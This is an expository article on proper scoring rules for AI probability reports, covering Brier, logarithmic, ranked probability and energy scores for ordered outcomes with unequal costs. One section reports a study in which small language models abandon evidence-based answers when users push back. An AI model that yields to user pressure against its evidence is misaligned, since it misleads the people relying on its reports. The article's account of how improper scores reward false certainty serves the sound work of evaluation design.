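# Scoring AI Probability Reports When Outcomes Are Ordered and Errors Have Unequal Costs

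## How are probability reports scored, and what makes a score reward honesty?

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability report based on the outcome that later occurred. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to check weather forecasts. Economists and psychologists adopted them to get people to report their opinions honestly, and AI developers now use them to test and train language models that state probabilities. A score can be computed without knowing the "right" probability, which is never known for a one-off event.

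Suppose an AI system reads the first account of an incident, such as a leak at a chemical plant, and estimates how severe it will turn out to be. It reports a probability for each of four levels: 0.50 for none, 0.30 for minor, 0.15 for serious and 0.05 for catastrophic, which add up to 1. A week later, the plant's operator knows the actual level and wants to judge how good the report was.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

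The usual score for probability reports is the Brier score, devised by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does.

With more than two outcomes, one squares the gap for every outcome and adds up:

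Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here yₖ is 1 for the level that occurred and 0 for all the others. If the leak proves serious, the report above scores 0.50² + 0.30² + (0.15 − 1)² + 0.05² = 1.065. The sum runs from 0, for certainty in the right level, to 2, for certainty in a wrong one. (With two outcomes the sum counts the same gap twice, so Brier's own figures for rain are double the ones most people would quote today.)

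The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability the report gave to the outcome that occurred. It goes back to Good in 1952. The score does not depend on how the report spread the rest of its probability. The penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when p is zero. People who use the score in practice tend to set a minimum p. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, clipped every report to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the penalty at about 6.9.

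For the report of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the two scores (with natural logarithms) come out like this:

| Level that occurs | Reported probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.69 |
| Minor | 0.30 | 0.765 | 1.20 |
| Serious | 0.15 | 1.065 | 1.90 |
| Catastrophic | 0.05 | 1.265 | 3.00 |

Papers differ on whether a higher score is better or worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat it as a penalty to minimise, as most recent work does, and admit that "loss function" would be the better name. The formulas below treat scores as penalties.

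### Proper and strictly proper scores

The reason for squaring the gap, rather than just taking its size, has to do with a complaint that opens Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Weather forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could either ignore the grading or let it determine their forecasts, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to write down anything except what they thought.

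The modern definition makes this exact. Let q stand for the probabilities that the forecaster really holds, and p for the ones that go into the report. The expected score S(p, q) is the average of the score of p over the possible outcomes, with the weights taken from q. A scoring rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q,

so that no other report has a better expected score than the true one. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q, so that every other report does strictly worse. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement to John McCarthy in 1956 (better known, they note, for designing the programming language Lisp). The word "proper" seems to come from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

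The difference between proper and strictly proper matters because a rule that is only proper can let a dishonest report score as well as an honest one. For example, a rule might charge 0 if the level with the highest reported probability occurs, and 1 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery call the reward version of this rule the zero-one score and class it as proper but not strictly proper. If the true probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the honest report has an expected charge of 0.5, and so does a report of 100% for "none". The rule therefore gives a forecaster no reason to report the 5% chance of catastrophe.

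For a human forecaster, q is a belief. The term "belief" applies more loosely to a trained model, but the mathematics does not depend on the model having beliefs. One can instead read q as the frequency of each level, given the information the model receives. A strictly proper score then has its lowest average when the model's reports match those frequencies.

### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

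The proof for two outcomes takes one line of algebra. Suppose the event has probability q and the report is p. With probability q the score is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the report cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The true probability q is therefore the unique best report, as "strictly proper" requires.

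In the leak example, the chance that the incident proves serious or worse is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. An honest report of 0.2 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Reporting 0 raises that to 0.20, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

The proof also shows that a report that is off by ε worsens the expected Brier score by ε², whatever q is and whether the report is too high or too low, as Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*. An error of 0.1 worsens the expected score by only 0.01.

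The same algebra works for four levels, because each term of the sum scores a yes-or-no question about one level. The expected score is Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² + 1 − Σₖ qₖ². Again, only the first part depends on the report, and it is zero only when all four probabilities are right. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Under that score, reporting p instead of q worsens the expected score by Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when p = q.

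### Absolute error, a rule that rewards exaggeration

Now drop the square and score the report by |p − y|. This looks like a harmless simplification, and arguably a more natural measure of how far off the report was. The expected score becomes

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which is a straight line in p. A straight line has no dip in the middle, so its lowest point is at one end. If q is below ½ the line slopes upward and the best report is 0. If q is above ½ the best report is 1. With q = 0.2, the honest report of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.32, and a flat "this will not happen" has 0.20. With q = 0.7, honesty gets 0.42 and false certainty gets 0.30. Only at exactly q = ½ does exaggeration bring no gain, and there every report does equally well.

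Training a model on absolute error would teach it to answer "zero" for every event that is less likely than not, which includes nearly all catastrophes. The four-level version has the same flaw. The absolute gaps add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability reported for the level that occurred, so the best strategy is to put all the probability on the most likely level. For the leak, the honest report has an expected score of 1.27 (lower is better), while a report of 100% for "none", which leaves out the 5% chance of catastrophe, has an expected score of 1.00.

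Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, supply a quick check for yes-or-no questions. Write S₁(p) for the score when the event happens and S₀(p) for the score when it does not. If both are smooth and the score is proper, then at every p between 0 and 1 the slopes must satisfy

S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p).

The Brier score has slope 2p if the event does not happen and −2(1 − p) if it does. For the logarithmic score, the corresponding slopes are 1/(1 − p) and −1/p. In both cases the sizes of the slopes are in the ratio p to 1 − p, which is the ratio needed to reward honesty. The slopes for absolute error are 1 and −1, which have that ratio only at p = ½.

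### Calibration, and telling cases apart

Honest reports can still be useless. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it reports. For outcomes with several levels, *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) sets a stricter condition. Among all the occasions on which the forecaster issues the same full set of probabilities, each level must occur as often as that set states. A system that reports each level's long-run frequency for every incident is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a dripping tap the same probabilities as an explosion.

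The missing ability is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case where it didn't (ties count half). Coin-flipping gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

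Suppose 30 of 100 incidents prove serious or worse. One system reports a probability of 0.3 for every incident. A second splits the incidents into a higher-risk half, where 25 of 50 prove serious or worse, and a lower-risk half, where 5 of 50 do. It reports 0.5 for each incident in the higher-risk half and 0.1 for each in the lower-risk half. A third splits them the same way but reports 0.8 and 0.4.

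| Reports | Calibrated? | AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 always | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 or 0.1 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | No | 0.74 | 0.26 |

A check of calibration alone cannot separate the constant 0.3 from the reports of 0.5 and 0.1, and the AUROC cannot separate those from the reports of 0.8 and 0.4. The Brier score separates all of them, and puts the alarmist system below the one that makes no distinctions at all. This is no accident of the numbers. Bröcker proved that, for any finite set of outcomes, every strictly proper score splits on average into

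uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score from always reporting the base rate, here 0.21. Sorting the incidents into halves subtracts 0.04, and overstating every probability by 0.3 adds 0.3² = 0.09. The total is the 0.26 score (0.21 − 0.04 + 0.09).

Leading language models have shown a problem similar to the alarmist system's, except that their probabilities were too low. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models published experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards, using the true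 answers, corrected much of the miscalibration but could not change the ranking. An open model that the team trained on the logarithmic score did better on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820.

A single score that covers both abilities is hard to interpret by itself. Because the Brier score's uncertainty term depends on the cases, a poorly calibrated model can get a better (lower) score on one set of cases than a perfectly calibrated model gets on another. Hoessly simulated a model of osteoporosis whose every prediction was 0.1 too high (up to a ceiling of 1), and a model of smoking that reported the exact true probabilities. The biased model had a median Brier score of 0.064 and the perfect one 0.168, because osteoporosis was rare in the data and smoking was not. Comparing scores is therefore safe only when they come from the same cases. *Can LLMs Predict the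 Future?* (2026), which scores language models on prediction-market questions, compares each model with the base rate within the same group of questions for a similar reason.

### One formula for ranking and for training

Scoring rules can be used both to evaluate AI systems and to train them. An evaluator averages each system's score over a shared set of resolved cases and ranks the systems by the result. A developer can use the same formula, with its sign flipped, as the training reward, so that the model learns to give reports that score well. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model on five strictly proper rules, including the Brier score, and compared the copies by Brier score, logarithmic score, calibration and AUROC. An improper rule is harmful in both uses, but probably more so in training, because the optimiser searches for whatever reports score best.

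Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper. All of them give the true probabilities the best expected score, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this can persist even with unlimited data. Real forecasters are all imperfect, so somebody has to decide which mistakes matter. For graded risks like the chemical leak, that requires two decisions.

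One question is whether the score should take the order of the outcomes into account. "None, minor, serious, catastrophic" runs from least to most severe, but the Brier score treats these as four unrelated labels, so reordering them would not change the score. If the leak proves catastrophic, a forecaster who expected "serious" was surely closer than one who expected "none". The ranked probability score is the standard way to give credit for being closer.

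The other is whether some errors should be penalized more than others. The Brier score adds the same expected penalty, ε², whether a report is too high or too low by ε. For rare harms, this produces rankings that many people will dislike. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 10%. Hoessly compares a model that reports 0% with one that reports 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the model that rules out the catastrophe scores better. A safety engineer would very likely prefer the model that reports 25%, and would want a score that favors it without giving models a reason to misreport.

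## What does the Brier score miss when outcomes are ordered?

Suppose the chemical leak turns out to be catastrophic. Two systems had each given that level a probability of 0.3, but they spread the remaining 0.7 differently.

| Report | None | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Report A assigns half its probability to "serious", one level below the actual outcome, while Report B assigns half to "none". Anyone who relied on A would have been much better prepared, yet both reports have a Brier score of 0.76. The sum for A is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.5² + (0.3 − 1)², and the sum for B has the same four squares in a different order.

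This happens with every report. If level j occurs, multiplying out the squares gives

Brier score = 1 − 2pⱼ + Σₖ pₖ².

Shuffling the probabilities of the wrong levels changes neither pⱼ nor the sum of squares, so it cannot change the score. The logarithmic score doesn't separate the two reports either, since both get 1.20. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the open-source library scoringrules, gives an extreme case. When the third of three levels occurs, a forecaster who was certain of the second gets the same Brier score as one who was certain of the first.

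The Brier score is strictly proper whether or not the outcomes are ordered. *Scoring rules*, a wiki page on the LessWrong discussion forum, therefore goes too far when it calls the score "inappropriate for ordinal variables" with three or more values. The order still matters because, in practice, forecasters don't know the true probabilities.

### One Brier score for each boundary

The four-level Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities reported for each level (none, minor, serious and catastrophic). The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up the squared errors in three probabilities, one for each boundary between adjacent levels (minor or worse, serious or worse, and catastrophic). Each of these three is an exceedance probability, the total probability reported for a level and every level above it.

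| Boundary | Report A | Squared error | Report B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Serious or worse | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Catastrophic | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| **RPS** | | **0.54** | | **1.10** |

In general, with K levels, let Eⱼ be the exceedance probability at boundary j, and let oⱼ be 1 if the outcome lies above that boundary and 0 if not. Then

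RPS = Σⱼ (Eⱼ − oⱼ)², with j running from 1 to K − 1.

Most papers add up probabilities from the bottom of the scale rather than the top. That replaces Eⱼ with 1 − Eⱼ and oⱼ with 1 − oⱼ, which leaves every squared difference unchanged.

Since each term is a two-outcome Brier score, the proof that the RPS is strictly proper needs almost no new work. Let Qⱼ be the true exceedance probability at boundary j. By the algebra for two outcomes, the expected value of term j is (Eⱼ − Qⱼ)² + Qⱼ(1 − Qⱼ), so

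expected RPS = Σⱼ (Eⱼ − Qⱼ)² + Σⱼ Qⱼ(1 − Qⱼ).

The report affects only the first sum, which is zero when every reported exceedance probability is correct and positive otherwise. The exceedance probabilities determine the whole report. The lowest level has probability 1 − E₁, the highest has Eₖ₋₁ (with k = K), and each level in between has the difference between the exceedance probabilities on either side of it. So only the report with the true probabilities achieves the minimum.

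Take the original leak report of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and suppose those are the true probabilities. The exceedance probabilities are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. Honesty has an expected RPS of 0.46, and a flat "none" has 0.75. Level by level, the two scores look like this:

| Level that occurs | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.29 |
| Minor | 0.765 | 0.29 |
| Serious | 1.065 | 0.89 |
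| Catastrophic | 1.265 | 1.79 |

The RPS rises much more steeply towards the catastrophic end, where the reported probabilities are low. "None" and "minor" tie because the reported chance of "minor or worse" is 0.50, which is equally far from 0 and 1. In general, the RPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the report's median.

Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026) use that property in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, calibrated to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Their method keeps every level that would give an RPS below a cutoff if it were the right answer, which always produces an unbroken run of levels around the median. For example, if doctors are split between "under one year" and "over five years" for a patient's survival, and the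 set includes both, it also includes every level in between.

### Two levels, and two ways of normalising

With two levels there is one boundary, so the RPS is (p − y)², the usual Brier score for a yes-or-no question. Haas and colleagues state this, as does Galdran (2023) in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*. But Galdran sums the Brier score over both levels, which makes it twice as large.

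The factor K − 1, the number of boundaries between categories, is more troublesome because sources differ on whether to divide by it. *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”* (Tippett, 2008) defines the RPS as a plain sum, as meteorologists often do, and so does the scoringrules documentation. Galdran, like Haas and colleagues, divides the sum by K − 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Reports A and B then get 0.18 and 0.37 instead of 0.54 and 1.10.

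Dividing the ranked probability score (RPS) by K − 1, where K is the number of levels, doesn't change any ranking on a single scale, but it matters when an evaluator averages over questions with different numbers of levels. Under the plain sum, the worst error scores 5 on a six-level question and 1 on a yes-or-no question, so the six-level questions can dominate the average. Dividing by K − 1 makes the maximum 1 for both. Anyone comparing published RPS figures should check whether they were divided by K − 1.

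### Epstein, Murphy and "sensitive to distance"

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the RPS in 1969 for weather forecasts in ranked categories. Allan Murphy proved the same year that it is strictly proper, and compared it with the Brier score in papers published in 1970 and 1971. The compact formula used today is Murphy's restatement of Epstein's.

"Closer to the truth" still needed a definition. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, give the one that Staël von Holstein proposed in 1970. In terms of exceedance probabilities, report B is more distant from the level that occurred than report A if the two differ and

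- at every boundary below that level, B's exceedance probability is no higher than A's;
- at every boundary above that level, B's exceedance probability is no lower than A's.

Equivalently, you can turn B into A by moving probability only towards the level that occurred. In the leak example, this means moving 0.4 from "none" to "serious". A score is sensitive to distance if the more distant report always scores worse.

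The RPS passes this test. The correct exceedance probability is 1 at each boundary below the level that occurred and 0 at each boundary above it. B's probability is at least as far from the correct value as A's at every boundary, and farther at one or more, so B's total squared error is larger.

Carvalho and colleagues use the RPS to reward peer reviewers, with the other reviewers' grades used in place of the unknown true quality. In their example, four reviewers grade a manuscript 0, 0, 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. A rule that rewards only exact agreement gives nothing to the reviewers who said 1 and 4. Under the RPS (flipped and shifted so that higher is better), they get 8.42 and 8.17, compared with 9.17 for the pair who agreed. The reviewer one grade away from the pair therefore scores slightly higher than the reviewer four grades away.

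The RPS is not the only score with both properties. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* constructs whole families of strictly proper scores that are sensitive to distance. A simple one in the scoringrules documentation puts a logarithmic score at each boundary in place of the Brier score. Reports A and B then get 1.53 and 2.81. (Whether closeness deserves credit at all is a matter of dispute: *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* argues that it adds nothing to the usual aims of scoring.)

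Staël von Holstein's definition also leaves many pairs of reports unranked. In Galdran's example, the middle of three levels occurs, and the two reports are (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The second has more probability on the right level and less above it, but more below it, so neither report is more distant than the other. The RPS still ranks them, giving the first the better score, 0.18 against 0.205. Galdran regards this as a hidden preference for symmetry and proposes replacing the RPS with the square of the average absolute error over the boundaries.

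The replacement has the same problem as absolute error. It isn't a proper score, although Galdran lists it as one. Suppose each of three levels has a true probability of one third. An honest report then has an expected score of 0.204, while a report of 100% for the middle level has a better expected score of 0.167. A model trained on this score would learn to report 100% for the middle level when all three levels were equally likely.

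### The RPS on medical images

Galdran's experiments are still useful evidence about the ordinary RPS. They used a neural network that graded heart ultrasound images for aortic stenosis (three levels) and retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease (five levels). Galdran sorted the test images by the network's score on each, discarded the worst a few at a time, and measured how well the network's best guesses agreed with the true grades on the rest. If a score is worst on the most serious mistakes, agreement should rise quickly. The agreement summed over all the steps was 14.76 with the RPS and 13.46 with the Brier score on the heart images, and 17.81 with the RPS and 17.36 with the Brier score on the eye images.

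Agreement was measured with quadratic-weighted kappa, which also penalises distant errors more, so it is unsurprising that the RPS did better. The individual cases are more informative. The eye image with the worst RPS was a healthy one (grade 1) for which the network had put most of its probability on grade 5. The image with the worst logarithmic score was another healthy one, which the network had classified as grade 2.

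### Language models under pressure from a user

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, March 2026) applies the RPS to language models. It tests whether a model given evidence sticks to it when a user disagrees.

Koneru and colleagues used 770 claims from the Fourth and Fifth US National Climate Assessments, government reports whose expert authors attach a confidence level to each finding. The experts had rated 172 of the claims "very high", 415 "high", 170 "medium" and 13 "low", and the model had to name the experts' rating. The outcome was therefore an expert judgement rather than an event, but the four levels are still ordered. Koneru and colleagues rejected the Brier and logarithmic scores because these treat all mistakes as equally wrong, and used the undivided RPS over the three boundaries between levels.

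They tested 19 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, all small compared with the leading systems. They took the probability each model gave to each of the four answer letters and rescaled the four to add up to 1, rather than asking the models to state probabilities.

Each model saw each claim in 16 conditions, which combined four amounts of evidence with four kinds of user. The evidence ranged from the claim alone, to a summary of the supporting research, to a list of research gaps, to the experts' explanation of their confidence. The user was neutral, stated a contrary belief, doubted the right answer, or cited other researchers who disagreed. Users who weren't neutral always pushed for the far end of the scale, which was "low" if the experts had said "high" or "very high" and "very high" otherwise.

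The choice of score matters in this design because the Brier score is 2 for any model that is certain of a wrong level, while the RPS increases with distance from the right answer. A model that gives in completely is two or three levels off and gets an RPS of 2 or 3. A model that is just as certain but only one level off gets 1.

Many models changed their answers under pressure from the user. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B picked the experts' level 52.9% of the time for a neutral user and 4.3% of the time for one who cited other researchers. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% under appeals to authority, but to 14.7% when the user expressed doubt. All three neutral scores were below the 53.9% that a model would get by always answering "high". The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% both with and without an appeal to authority, which looks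 more like a fixed tendency to answer "high" than resistance to pressure.

More evidence did not always help. These are the accuracies when the user cited other researchers:

| Model | Claim only | + research summary | + research gaps | + experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
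| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

The research summary lowered accuracy for Gemma and Llama, and the list of gaps lowered it further. Perhaps the admission of uncertainty made the models more likely to agree with the user. The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the experts' explanation normally uses the standard confidence terms and so nearly states the answer.

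Gemma-3-12B's RPS got worse at the same two steps and recovered at the last. Koneru and colleagues conclude that its errors became more distant as well as more frequent. That may be true, but an average RPS cannot establish it, because the average also rises when errors only become more frequent. For example, if a model is always certain and its every error is two levels off, a fall in accuracy from 26.9% to 11.7% raises its average RPS from 1.46 to 1.77. The average RPS of the wrong answers alone, or a count of errors by distance, would separate the two effects.

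Koneru and colleagues used the full probabilities to measure how widely each model spread its probability over the four levels, which accuracy cannot show. Qwen2.5-32B's spread was about that of a 90–10 split between neighbouring levels. A version of the same model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was closer to 70–30 or 50–50. When both are wrong by the same number of levels, the model with the more concentrated probabilities will usually have the worse RPS.

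### Forecasting platforms

Questions with ordered answers, such as price or date ranges, are common in forecasting contests. Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithmic score (*Scores FAQ*), so forecasters there get no credit for a near miss on a multiple-choice question, even if its options have an obvious order.

The forecasting tournament ACE, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, came closer to using the RPS. Over four years, it included hundreds of geopolitical questions with two to five possible answers, which were ordered for some questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, write the tournament's overall accuracy measure as an ordinary Brier score, averaged over the days a question was open and then over questions. But they designed their method for separating calibration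 from discrimination to also accept a Brier score for ordered answers.

### Equal steps and equal penalties

The RPS uses only the order of the levels. A report that is certain of the wrong level gets a score equal to the number of boundaries between that level and the true one. Confusing "none" with "minor" therefore scores 1, and so does confusing "serious" with "catastrophic", although the second mistake could lead to many more deaths.

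The score also depends on how the scale happens to be divided into categories. If the plant operator split "minor" into "minor without injuries" and "minor with injuries", the penalty for mistaking a serious leak for no leak would rise from 2 to 3, even though the leak and the mistake were the same. Dividing by the number of boundaries reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the penalty still rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The obvious remedy is to weight the boundaries, an option the scoringrules documentation mentions.

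The direction of an error doesn't affect the penalty either. Predicting "none" with certainty before a catastrophe gets a penalty of 3, and so does predicting a catastrophe with certainty when nothing happens. The same holds for small errors, because the expected penalty at each boundary is (Eⱼ − Qⱼ)². In Hoessly's example, where a catastrophe has a 10% chance, a model that reports 0% still beats one that reports 25%, provided both are right about the lower boundaries.

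## How do energy scores handle uneven and many-sided severity?

The ranked probability score (RPS) only counts the levels between a report and the outcome. The energy score replaces the count with a distance the evaluator chooses, so the step up to "catastrophic" can be much larger than the step up to "minor".

Write d(i, j) for the distance between outcomes i and j, with d(i, i) = 0. Let X and X′ be two levels drawn independently at random, using the reported probabilities, and let y be the level that occurred. Then

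energy score = E d(X, y) − ½ E d(X, X′),

where E means the average over the draws. The average distance from the outcome, E d(X, y), measures how far off the report was. The average distance between two draws, E d(X, X′), measures how spread out it was. Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score for straight-line distances between numbers or points in space. With other distances the formula is the same and the usual name is "kernel score". (The word "energy" comes from the formula's resemblance to potential energy in physics, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.)

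The score needs the subtraction to be proper, even though it gives a report credit for being vague. Suppose the true probabilities for the leak are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and neighbouring levels are 1 apart. An honest report is on average 0.915 from the outcome, while a flat "none" is only 0.75 away, so distance alone rewards false certainty, just as absolute error does. Subtracting half the spread lowers the honest report's score to 0.46 but leaves the flat "none" at 0.75, because it has no spread.

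### Which distances work

Let q be the true probabilities and p the report. If d(i, j) = d(j, i), multiplying out the expected scores shows that p does worse than honesty by

−½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) d(i, j).

The errors pᵢ − qᵢ always add up to zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. So the score is proper if the double sum is never positive for any numbers that add up to zero, and strictly proper if it is negative whenever the numbers aren't all zero. Mathematicians call a symmetric distance that meets the first condition conditionally negative definite. This means that for any two reports, the average distance between a draw from one and a draw from the other must be at least as large as the average distance between two draws from the same report, averaged over the two reports.

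Most obvious choices of distance pass, but a table of distances filled in by hand can fail. Suppose an evaluator puts "none" and "minor" 1 apart, "minor" and "serious" 1 apart, and "none" and "serious" 8 apart. If the truth is a 50–50 chance of "none" or "serious", the honest report has an expected score of 2. A report of 100% for "minor", an outcome that cannot happen, has a better expected score of 1.

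Waghmare and Ziegel show that a kernel score is proper exactly when the outcomes can be placed as points in a space, possibly with many dimensions, so that d is the squared straight-line distance between them. The report then corresponds to the average of these points, weighted by its probabilities, and the score is the squared distance from that average to the point for the actual outcome. Values of d of 1, 1 and 8 would require three points that are 1, 1 and about 2.83 apart, which is impossible because two sides of length 1 can span a distance of at most 2. The 8 could therefore be at most 4.

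The same picture gives both of the familiar scores:

- If all levels are equally far apart, the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With d = 1 for every pair, the score is half the Brier score.
- If d(i, j) = |i − j|, each boundary gets a dimension of its own. "None" is at (0, 0, 0), "minor" at (1, 0, 0), "serious" at (1, 1, 0) and "catastrophic" at (1, 1, 1). The weighted average of these points is the list of exceedance probabilities, so its squared distance from the outcome is the RPS.

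### Severity values and boundary weights

For uneven steps, give each level a severity value and let the distance between two levels be the difference between their values. Take 0 for "none", 1 for "minor", 4 for "serious" and 14 for "catastrophic". The steps are now 1, 3 and 10, and the score becomes an RPS with those weights on its boundaries:

score = 1 × (E₁ − o₁)² + 3 × (E₂ − o₂)² + 10 × (E₃ − o₃)².

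Eⱼ and oⱼ mean the same as in the plain RPS. Here are reports A and B from the previous section, which both gave 0.3 to the catastrophe that occurred:

| Boundary | Weight | A: weighted squared error | B: weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Serious or worse | 3 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| **Score** | | **5.03** | **6.23** |

The distance formula gives the same scores. Report A's average distance from the outcome is 7.70, and subtracting half its spread, 2.67, leaves 5.03. For report B, 9.30 minus 3.07 leaves 6.23.

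A report that puts all its probability on the wrong level now scores the difference between the two levels' severity values. Confusing "none" with "minor" scores 1, and confusing "serious" with "catastrophic" scores 10. Using severity values also keeps penalties from growing when a level is split in two, as they do under the plain RPS. If the plant operator splits "minor" into two levels with values 0.8 and 1.5, mistaking a serious leak for no leak still scores 4.

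The score is strictly proper when each level has a distinct severity value. If two levels share a value, the boundary between them has weight zero, so the score does not depend on how a report divides its probability between them.

Some outcomes come as numbers rather than levels, such as the tonnes of chemical released. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles these by adding up the squared error of the exceedance probability over every possible threshold:

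CRPS = ∫ (E(z) − o(z))² dz.

Here E(z) is the reported probability of an outcome above z, and o(z) is 1 if the outcome was above z and 0 if not. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS is the energy score for the distance |x − y|. The severity-weighted RPS is therefore also a CRPS. When a report puts all its probability on the values 0, 1, 4 and 14, E(z) is constant between them, so the integral reduces to the sum of three squared errors, each multiplied by the width of its interval (1, 3 or 10).

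The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so if the severity values are losses in millions of dollars, report A's score is 5.03 million dollars. The CRPS of a single-number prediction is its absolute error, so an evaluator can compare a system that outputs only "4" with one that reports probabilities.

Weather forecasters who care most about extremes put weights on the thresholds of the CRPS. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) describe this for Swiss heat forecasts in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*. They note that it gives the same score as stretching the scale of outcomes and then using the ordinary CRPS, so choosing boundary weights is the same decision as choosing severity values. If the weights rise with severity, the stretching is convex (*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*,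 2022), and each extra unit at the top of the scale counts for more than one at the bottom.

### Where severity values could come from

The simplest way to set the values is to use measured losses. If past minor leaks cost the company 1 million dollars on average, serious ones 4 million and catastrophic ones 14 million, the values can be 1, 4 and 14. Where there are no such records, one could ask the people responsible how many minor leaks would be as bad as one serious leak. Their answers will differ, but this can only affect how imperfect reports rank, because honest reporting has the best expected score under any distinct values fixed in advance.

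The ranking can change a lot, though, and realistic values for disasters cause problems. If the values are deaths, at 0, 1, 10 and 1,000, the boundary weights are 1, 9 and 990, and reports A and B score 485.5 and 488.6. The two are nearly tied again because almost the whole score now depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which was 0.3 in both. On a test set with only a few catastrophes, those cases would probably decide which system ranked first.

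An evaluator could take logarithms to compress the range of values. With log₁₀(1 + deaths) as the value, A and B score 0.99 and 1.30, a clear difference. But this scale treats 1,000 deaths as only about three times as bad as 10, which hardly anyone believes. I suspect no single scale both represents the harm accurately and gives a stable ranking from a small test set, so it may be better to report the score under two or three scales.

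### The exponent

Evaluators can also raise the distances to a power β, so that d(i, j) = |sᵢ − sⱼ|^β, where sᵢ is the severity value of level i. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2. As β approaches 0, all the distances approach 1 and the score approaches half the Brier score. Larger exponents make long distances count for more. With the values 0, 1, 4 and 14, the scores of A and B after a catastrophe are:

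| Exponent β | Report A | Report B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
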